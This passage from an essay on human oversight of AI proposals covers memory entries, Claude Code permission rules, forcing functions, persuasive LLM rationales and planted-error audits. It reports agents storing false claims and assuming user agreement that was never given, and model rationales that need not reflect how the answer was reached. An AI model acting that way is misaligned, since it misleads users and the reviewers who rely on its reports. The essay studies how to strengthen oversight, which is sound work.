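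A reviewer may also misjudge where an entry will apply. In a forum post, *Rules vs. Memories and Global vs. Project*, a user of the code editor Cursor said that memories they had approved about particular projects were later applied to every project. Cursor's documentation had described memories as limited to one project. This is a single complaint, but it shows why Copilot's prompt now states who will see an entry.

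Stored memory can make an assistant's own proposal look like an instruction from the user, even if the user never accepted it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found this in tests of two personal agents. With one model, turning memory on made the agents wrongly assume agreement more often, by 14 percentage points in one agent and 11 in the other.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) comes closest to measuring how people review rules or memories. It tested requests for actions whose danger depends on what the agent did earlier. Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the fullest display. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). Calculated from these rates, d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell the two kinds of request apart, rose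 from about 1.3 to 1.8. Participants were therefore more discerning as well as more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from adding information. A prompt for a new rule could also list past cases the rule would have covered, though nobody seems to have tested this on memories.

### Why wrong entries stay

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. Only about 2.2% of references to files and folders were wrong. When moving a file made references outdated, developers corrected 61% of them, usually in the same change. References that they didn't fix quickly tended to stay wrong for months.

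Rules about which parts of a program may use which others fared worse. Existing code already violated 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day the rules were written, and it still violated nearly all of those 33 when the study ended. A wrong file name causes a visible failure as soon as an agent tries to open the file, but code can contradict a rule without causing any failure.

However, many of these rules were not mistakes. Some described a change the team was still making, such as phasing out an old library. Most came from edits with no sign of an agent, so they are evidence of how long a false statement can last in these files, not of how well people review a machine's proposals.

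Correcting an agent's memory may not remove the error either. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), about 75% of the wrong claims that two agents had saved were still in their notes after two rounds of explicit editing, although failures on later tasks fell from about 36% to about 30%. One strong instruction before the agent wrote the note worked about as well as both rounds of correction, which is a reason to spend effort when a memory is first saved. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also found that an old memory could still sway an answer after the agent had recognised the newer one.

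Copilot stores each project fact with a reference to the code that supports it, checks the fact against that code before using it, and deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. This restores some of the lost chances to reject a bad entry, although software now does the checking instead of a person. It works less well for personal preferences, which have no code to be checked against.

### Standing rules in Claude Code

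Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. (Anthropic doesn't state that these are shares of all users, but the figures add up to almost exactly the 49.5%.)

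Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines users who once silenced a harmless prompt with users who never see one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Writing a rule is often a sensible response to too many prompts. A programmer who gets 200 prompts a day and takes five seconds on each spends about 17 minutes a day on them. If that programmer would catch dangerous commands no more often than Anthropic's paid testers did, removing the prompts loses little protection. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests without asking would save much of this time at little risk, and might leave the programmer more attention for the remaining prompts.

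A rule that allows all Python commands is harder to defend, since it also allows a program that deletes files or uploads passwords. Some users may not have realised how much they were allowing. Others may run the agent in an isolated environment, where a broad rule can do little harm. Anthropic's figures don't separate these groups, so they show that people have given up many chances to object, but not how many of those people were careless.

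The software's design probably matters as much as the users' caution. When someone chooses "always allow" for a command in OpenCode, another programming agent, the rule covers only a family of commands such as "git commit" (*Harness Engineering*, 2026). In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command overrides any rule that allows it, and users can inspect both kinds with the /permissions command (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). But forbidding a delete command would not stop an approved Python program from deleting the same files.

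Claude Code's automated checker ignores the broadest rules while it runs, but leaves them in the settings file. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, perhaps months after the user has forgotten writing them.

### When approvals become data

An approval can also affect later proposals even when nobody intends it as a rule. When a newcomer declines a suggestion in Wikipedia's "Add a link" task, the software uses that answer to avoid showing the suggestion again. When a newcomer accepts one, the software counts that as a success, even if a patroller later reverts the edit.

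If an editor's correction doesn't reach the software, the software may suggest the same wrong link to the next newcomer. Wikimedia Phabricator's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* quotes an English Wikipedia editor who had to remove one link from the article on Cecil Duncan three times. The link led to a hockey association that existed from 1906 to 1909, but the article concerned a similarly named one from the 1940s. Each newcomer could have caught the mistake, but the software never received the editor's correction.

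The developers have proposed two fixes but haven't settled on either. The software could stop offering any suggestion that someone has reverted, or it could use reverts as negative examples when training the model. Both would let patrollers' decisions affect later suggestions, but reverts are imprecise. If an edit adds three links and a patroller undoes the whole edit because of one, the software could wrongly learn to reject the other two.

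A similar loop can form in agents' memories. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that agents that share a source or a prompt may repeat the same mistake, and their agreement can then look like independent confirmation. In one set of 133 high-impact candidate memories, human judges rejected every one that the system would have saved automatically, including 11 that had passed a verification check.

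### Recording exactly what someone approved

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to reuse approvals while limiting what each one covers. When a person approves an irreversible action, such as publishing a translation, the software stores the exact text, the evidence on the screen and the version of the policy in force. A separate program holds the password needed to publish, and it publishes only after confirming that the text hasn't changed since the approval and that the workflow passed through every required review.

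The software may reuse an old decision only if the policy is the same, the new case matches the old one exactly apart from minor differences in format, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. Permission to delete a to-do file, for example, could not be reused to approve a payment to a supplier. Each reuse creates a new record that links to the original decision. A log also records where people changed the machine's proposals, and an organisation can use it to write rules that skip some reviews.

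The researchers tested the design by replaying 271,035 past decisions, with no live reviewers. They counted how many reviews the software would have skipped and how often the person's recorded decision had differed.

| | Code review | Translation | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently | about 4% | about 32% | about 38% |
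| Reviews skipped after adding rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% (no rule added) |
| Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

The code review rule, which covered only changes to documentation, worked well. The translation rule let short, low-risk passages through if they passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. People had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it added. The log made it possible to trace the problem to that rule.

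Translators can disagree without either being wrong. In most of the disagreements the researchers could classify, translators had smoothed clumsy phrases or moved words around. The high rates for exact matches also suggest that people often make different choices about the same text, so one person's approval is a poor guide to what the next reviewer would want.

The design can prove that somebody approved a particular text, but not that they read it. If the original approval was careless, each reuse repeats the mistake. Bindschaedler and colleagues could identify the bad translation rule only because people had already reviewed every passage it would have exempted from review. Once an organisation puts such a rule into use, people stop reviewing the cases it covers, and the organisation can no longer measure disagreement with the rule unless it keeps sending some of those cases to a person.

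## Does making reviewers think before they approve help?

A careless approval does more harm when software reuses it or when it covers cases nobody has seen, so organisations have good reason to make reviewers think before approving. Most attempts change the approval screen, for example by temporarily hiding the machine's answer or showing more of its reasoning. Organisations can also hold reviewers responsible for the errors they approve, or add a second reviewer.

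### Delaying the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think before they go on. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and rules that require them to exclude another diagnosis first. People who get advice from a machine seem to form a general impression of how good it is, then follow or ignore it without weighing each suggestion. An interruption might make them consider the individual case.

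In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, chose which ingredient to remove from a list of about ten to cut the carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing another.

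In the ordinary version, workers saw the advice and an explanation at once. In the forcing versions, they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or got the advice only if they clicked a button. Choosing first should protect people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Waiting gives them time to form their own guess, and people who have asked for advice may read it more carefully.

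The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove. The third row follows approximately from the others.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

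The forcing steps clearly reduced automation bias, but they undid slightly less than half of the harm from wrong advice, measured against people without AI, who got 49% of the same meals right. The three steps did about equally well, so the experiment can't show which is best.

Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged, apparently because workers rejected slightly more of the good advice. That increase, about 5 percentage points, could be chance. If it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when more than about a fifth of suggestions are wrong, a far higher error rate than in most of the museum examples. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and a museum may mind adding a wrong date more than leaving one out.

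Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that lets reviewers choose their favourite approval screen could therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided the workers by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among workers above the median, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy mental effort.

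The evidence for this seems thin. The share of correct answers when the AI's suggestion was wrong rose by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other, which is hardly a difference. The gap was wider on the harder test of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, where one group rose from 2% to 11% and the other from 3% to 6%, but very few people in either group succeeded.

If the museum volunteer had to decide first, she would read the obituary and type in the birth year before the software showed her that the model proposed 1874. This is probably a very good check, but she would do nearly the whole job herself, and the model would provide a second check instead of saving her time. It might suit a few proposals where an error would be serious. A 30-second wait per proposal would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000, whether or not she used the time to think. Advice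 on request doesn't fit an approval queue well, because she can't approve a change she hasn't seen, but the screen could hide the model's arguments until she asked for them.

### Later trials of forcing

Forcing people to think first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent, with help from an AI's recommendation. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This result is stronger evidence than Buçinca and colleagues' own figures for their worry that forcing benefits some people more than others.

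*Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing people to think first may even have made automation bias worse. The research looked at people working with a language model that sometimes invented facts. The forcing steps included reading the source first, highlighting parts of it, and formulating an answer before seeing the model's. This may be because people who have just worked on a question feel that they have checked it, but that is only a guess.

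Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had better results with a language model in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews, and the model produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, some people had to answer short questions about what the plan assumed, some about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some about both. Others got no questions.

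The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both sets of questions seemed no better and possibly worse. But participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so once again their preferences didn't match what worked best.

This may be because a question about assumptions directs people to a place where the proposal could be wrong, while a "what if" question can be interesting to answer without revealing any fault. At the museum, a question like "Does the obituary give 1874 as the year of birth?" would target the mistake about the family's move much better than "Are you sure?" does. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no reliable difference, and it also gave no hint of what might be wrong. Still, reviewers who see the same question in the same wording 200 times a day will probably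 start to give the same answer every time.

Another option is to show reviewers only the evidence, without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people were about equally accurate with and without recommendations. But those who saw recommendations changed their decision threshold over time, while the others kept a steady, more cautious one. In the signal detection terms used earlier, the recommendations affected people's willingness to say yes more than their ability to tell correct from incorrect. The shift did no measurable harm in this experiment, and moving the threshold can be sensible if the AI proves reliable. It would matter more if the AI later got worse and the threshold didn't change.

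### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who can see a machine's reasons notice when those reasons are bad. They used three tasks, with about 100 online workers in each version of each task. In two of them, workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time.

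Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, workers who had AI help but no explanation got 89% right, better than either the AI or people alone. Those who also saw an explanation got 88%.

The average was similar because explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they learned the correct answer after each question and earned a bonus for every one they got right. Even explanations written by an expert brought no significant improvement.

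Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. People were then less likely to agree with the AI's uncertain answers, but the gain in accuracy was again too small to detect. This was partly because the AI made some of its mistakes with high confidence, and in those cases people saw only the argument for the wrong answer.

Explanations written by language models are much more fluent than highlighted words. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. The competition was run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the same recommendations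 with a written rationale.

With either kind of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationales made no difference when the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, meaning one about a verifiable fact. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts were affected as much as other evaluators.

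More agreement isn't necessarily bad, since the AI might have been right. But a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and found that adding rationales did not improve decisions compared with bare recommendations. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that, in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed.

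Lane and colleagues explain that a language model generates its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation, by producing plausible text. The rationale therefore need not reflect how the model reached its answer, and it can be just as convincing when the recommendation is bad. Reading it feels like checking the recommendation, even though the reviewer has seen only the model's argument for it.

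One encouraging result was that when the AI recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, evaluators who clicked around more overrode the recommendation more often, especially when they had a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them a specific claim to check in the application. They may also have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted to justify overriding the AI.

### Evidence that is quick to check

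In other experiments, explanations did reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and otherwise make little difference.

In one study, an AI told people which of a maze's four exits was correct, and it was wrong a fifth of the time. In one of the study's experiments, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

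On small and medium mazes, the drawn route didn't change how often people followed wrong advice. On large mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance. A small maze is easy to solve without help, but solving a large one takes a long time, and following a line until it hits a wall is much quicker. (The researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too, so the saving apparently has to be large.)

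The route through the maze differs from GPT-4's rationales because a wrong route has a visible fault, while a fluent paragraph on why a painter was probably born in 1874 may have none, even if it is wrong. For knowledge edits, the closest equivalent of the drawn route is the source passage, shown beside the proposed change with the relevant words highlighted. A reviewer who saw the sentence about the family's move would spot the museum's error in a few seconds.

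In the earlier museum calculation, 2-minute checks that caught 80% of errors saved time overall only if more than about 4% of proposals were wrong. If the passage cuts a check to 10 seconds, that threshold falls to about 0.35%. Checking all 10,000 of the better model's proposals, 1% of which are wrong, would then take the volunteer about 28 hours instead of 333, and would save 80 hours before subtracting the time spent checking. Even if she caught only 60% of the errors, because a short passage leaves out some context, she would still save 60 hours on the same basis.

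The ten seconds are a guess, and nobody seems to have tested this design on a real queue of knowledge edits. The software should copy the passage directly from the source, since a language model asked for a quotation may invent one. The passage also has to be long enough to show who and what the date refers to. Even a genuine passage can mislead, as some may have misled the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

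One passage also can't show that another source disagrees. If the database already cites a parish register for 1847, the screen could display that entry next to the obituary so that the volunteer can compare them. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' explanations for two answers, which didn't produce a clear gain, but a parish register and an obituary are much easier to compare than two sets of highlighted words.

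Some designers show only part of the evidence so that people have to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which such partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Locking the approve button until an editor opens the source, as Wikidata's developers planned, also adds effort. If people check more when checking is easy, effort spent finding the evidence is mostly wasted, and it would be better to put the evidence on the screen.

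### Holding reviewers accountable

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to check them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students doing a simulated flight task like the one described earlier. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking, because careful people may be more likely to feel responsible. The pilots' profession also already held them responsible for their decisions, so the experiment may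 have added little. Volunteers who approve edits under a username may be more like the students.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students with the worse aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. This is roughly what an organisation would want from calibrated trust, although even the better aid was far less reliable than a good language model would be on simple edits.

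What people are accountable for probably matters. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those judged on whether their forecasts came true became more accurate than those judged on how well they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. But unlike forecasters, who eventually learn what happened, a reviewer who approves a wrong date may never hear about it. Without some measure of the errors she let through, her manager can judge her only on procedure, such as whether she opened the source. If people blame her for bad approvals and never for bad rejections, her safest course is to reject anything doubtful.

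Paying people for the errors they catch has another difficulty. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it may become harder and more expensive.

If a check takes 2 minutes and reveals 80% of errors, reviewers who are paid only for the errors they catch need a bonus to cover their checking time. When 10% of proposals are wrong, the bonus must be worth 25 minutes' wages per catch. When 1% are wrong, it must be worth more than four hours' wages. The museum would lose money at that rate, because each error wastes only an hour. A hospital might find the bonus worthwhile if an error could kill someone, but its reviewers would earn one only once per 125 checks on average. They would also be tempted to reject good proposals in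 the hope of a bonus, unless the hospital penalised false rejections.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two who work independently should catch 96%, because an error gets through only if both miss it. The 96% figure depends on each of them checking as carefully as they would alone.

Skitka's experiment with co-pilots suggests that adding a second reviewer may not help. It compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pairs were just as likely as the students flying alone to follow wrong instructions from the automated aid and to miss events that it had not announced.

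The arithmetic may explain some of this, since people monitor automation poorly when they have other work. Another explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

Suppose two reviewers each rely on the other a little, and their individual catch rates fall from 80% to 55%. Together they would catch about 80% of bad proposals, the same as one careful reviewer, for twice the work. If either can reject a proposal, and each wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, the pair would also reject about 4% of good proposals.

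Two people can also miss the same errors when neither is loafing. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 31% of the errors that required them to know the emissions rules. If misses were independent, two such workers would catch 52%. But adding a second worker doesn't help when neither knows the rule. Anthropic's testers are an extreme example, since they would have added almost nothing to the company's automated checker.

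A second reviewer is therefore likely to be most useful if they know something the first doesn't, or look at different evidence. The software should also hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided. If the second volunteer sees that a colleague has already approved 1874, she has another reason to accept it, and the colleague may have approved it quickly because he knew she would check.

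### Whether the effects last

Almost all of this evidence comes from short experiments. The workers in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on the task. A single session can't show what happens when reviewers have to answer the same question for months. They may start answering it without thinking, or they may improve by learning which sources the model tends to misread.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people's interactions with AI change over time, notes that controlled studies of this kind typically last only weeks. They are hard to run because participants have to keep coming back, and some drop out.

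Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, worked with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. They discuss which features of such work an interface can improve and which it can't. A group of eight can show how the job changes as the novelty wears off, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much a new interface raises the share of errors that overseers catch.

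No trial seems to have shown that a forcing step or a better display of evidence still helps reviewers catch more of a language model's errors after several months. The museum could test this by showing the quoted passages to a randomly chosen half of its volunteers and comparing both groups' catch rates in the first and sixth months. It would need a supply of proposals it already knew were wrong.

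## Can planted errors measure and sustain attention?

The museum can plant proposals that it knows are wrong. A staff member changes a verified date and puts the change in the queue with a normal source link. The software records whether the volunteer rejects the change, then tells her it was a test. If she approved it, the software discards it before it reaches the database. The software also has to keep her answer out of any data used to train the model or suggest standing rules, because the system could otherwise learn the error.

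Planted errors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and reviewers who expect such tests may also look harder. Each use needs its own evidence, because tests could measure the catch rate accurately without changing anyone's habits, or keep reviewers alert while being too few or too unusual to measure much.

Several recent proposals for overseeing AI agents use planted errors to measure attention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both a company's automated monitors and its human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a way to use real past cases. People first judge the cases with plenty of time, and the organisation then compares those judgments with what overseers catch under a normal workload. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends also testing reviewers without the machine's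 help, which would help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of attention.

Testing the whole system can reveal little about the people in it. If the monitors stop 90% of planted flaws, an organisation has to plant 400 for 40 to reach a person.

### How many planted errors a measurement needs

If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. That interval is too wide for the museum to tell whether the reviewer catches more than half of the errors.

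Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the museum needs about 39 planted errors in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 in each period. If a volunteer reviews 1,000 proposals a month and 2% of them are planted, she sees 20 planted errors a month. The museum would then need about two months of data in each period to detect the larger fall, and more than a year in each to detect the smaller one.

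Pooling results across volunteers is much faster than measuring each one separately. Twenty volunteers who each see two planted errors a month provide 40 results a month, enough to show a large fall in the group's catch rate but not to identify whose attention has slipped. Anthropic's swapped-command experiment was a one-off pooled measurement, with one planted command per tester.

The museum should also plant some proposals that it has confirmed are correct, because planted errors alone can't reveal the false rejection rate.

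### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used planted errors on a large scale. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it. If not, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fictional item also gets a message. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

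Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests are needed to compare screeners fairly. To answer this, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual.

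| Reliability | Tests needed, first half-year | Tests needed, last half-year | Average of all eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had taken too few tests to reach 0.8. The number of tests needed had doubled because average scores had risen, which narrowed the gap between good and weak screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport was only certain to replace a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%.

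At 20 planted errors a month, the museum's volunteer would take almost 11 months to complete 214 tests. The airport's figures won't apply exactly to the museum, because reliability depends on how much the reviewers differ, but they are a good reason not to punish anyone over a few failed tests.

The study also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on projected images also did better on the covert tests, with the odds of success rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score. Because screeners detected projected items more often than real ones, the scores are more useful for comparing screeners or following a trend than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

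### What makes a planted error realistic

Weapons projected into X-ray images of baggage can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an unlikely situation, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of a bag or suitcase.

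Visible flaws affected detection less than clutter did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. They estimated that removing the flaws would lower the detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. The rate fell by about 10 points when they left out the simplest, least cluttered images, which show the kind of bag a real attacker would presumably avoid.

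The museum could make the same mistake by planting errors that look natural but are too easy to catch. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of rule-based errors. If the museum planted only the first kind and the model made equal numbers of both, the museum would measure a catch rate of 82% when the true rate was about 57%.

Swapping digits in a correct date also creates an error that the source plainly contradicts, so anyone who opens the source can catch it. The model's own mistakes may have some apparent support in the source, as 1874 does in the obituary. The model's past mistakes therefore make better tests than invented ones. But a collection of mistakes that reviewers caught will lack the kinds they usually miss. To include those, an expert has to recheck a random sample of approved proposals.

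### Do planted errors make people look harder?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that didn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The airports that adopted it may also have differed in other ways, such as training.

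Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with students, who searched for rare letters among similar ones. Adding displays that always contained a target helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, with almost no increase in false alarms. In the last experiment, the added displays raised the detection rate for the target they showed most often from 70.5% to 78.9%.

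The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. Planting wrong dates might therefore make the museum's volunteers better at spotting wrong dates but not wrong birthplaces, though letters are much simpler than facts about painters.

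Feedback wasn't essential, so the students seem to have searched better mainly because targets seemed more common. Those who got feedback on the planted targets found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%). But their advantage wasn't clearly different in the part of the experiment without planted targets, where nobody got feedback, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In other studies, planting targets mainly made people more suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) adds that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen searches.

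Chen and Howe spread planted targets throughout a simulated breast screening task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told the student participants about the planting, since a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. In the more realistic of their two experiments, these students found more targets than the comparison group but raised nearly three times as many false alarms, at a rate of about 20%. Their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without (d′) was about the same. But two people examined each image in the comparison group, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

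Extra suspicion may be more useful in an approval queue. The students had only the image, so a suspicious student could do little except look longer or report a target, whereas the museum's volunteer can open the obituary. If planted errors lead her to open more sources, she will catch more errors without rejecting more good dates, and her d′ will rise. If they only make her reject anything that looks odd, she will behave like the students. The museum needs planted good proposals to tell which has happened.

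Which decisions reviewers get feedback on also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and this effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every search. Such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, whereas messages about planted errors remind reviewers that errors exist. But Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that no fictional item is present may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

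Planting enough errors to change behaviour can take more time than it saves. Suppose 10 of the museum's 1,000 proposals are wrong. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 10%. If the museum's volunteers had the same miss rates as Wolfe's, they would then miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%, and so catch about 1.4 more. At 2 minutes per check, reviewing the planted errors would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, while the extra catches would save about an hour and a half. The museum would break even only if each extra catch saved about 2.4 hours. Planting 20 errors to measure the catch rate would add only 40 minutes of review.

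### Stack Exchange's review audits

Volunteers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, review new posts and suggested edits. Some used to approve everything, so the larger sites began mixing in tests called review audits.

Stack Exchange explains that software chooses these tests. For posts, it uses examples the community has already judged, such as a deleted spam answer or an answer with many upvotes and no downvotes, and it hides the votes and disguises the author. For suggested edits, it inserts random words that may look useful at first glance but make no sense. Reviewers who pass see a thank-you message, while those who fail see a warning that begins "STOP! Look and Listen" and advice to examine the post again.

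Repeated failures lead to suspension from reviewing. Under a later rule described by Stack Exchange, a first automatic suspension lasts two days. If a reviewer earns another within 30 days of the last one ending, the new suspension is twice as long, with no upper limit. After a longer gap, it is half as long as the last one, but at least two days.

It is unclear whether reviewers improve after failing audits. Supporters of the audits recall people who approved everything, served a suspension and came back as good reviewers, while others stopped reviewing. At least one person received ten suspensions in under five months in 2013, before the penalties increased. In July 2020, Stack Exchange said it would track how many suspended reviewers returned and how many earned another suspension, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

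Even those figures could mislead, because the average score rises if careless reviewers leave, and an individual's score can rise by chance. Suppose a site suspended anyone who failed three of ten audits. A reviewer who normally passes 90% would have about a 7% chance of failing at least three. After the suspension, that reviewer would pass about 90% again, so the suspension would seem to have worked even if it had no effect.

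Automatically chosen tests are also sometimes wrong. People may vote for a poor post without knowing the site's rules, and the software then counts approval as the correct answer. Chris S, a moderator on Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, reported a failure rate above 50% in some areas and thought either answer was defensible on many of the tests. If a tenth of the answers in a test set are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores only 90%. Worse, a reviewer who trusts those answers may learn to approve bad posts.

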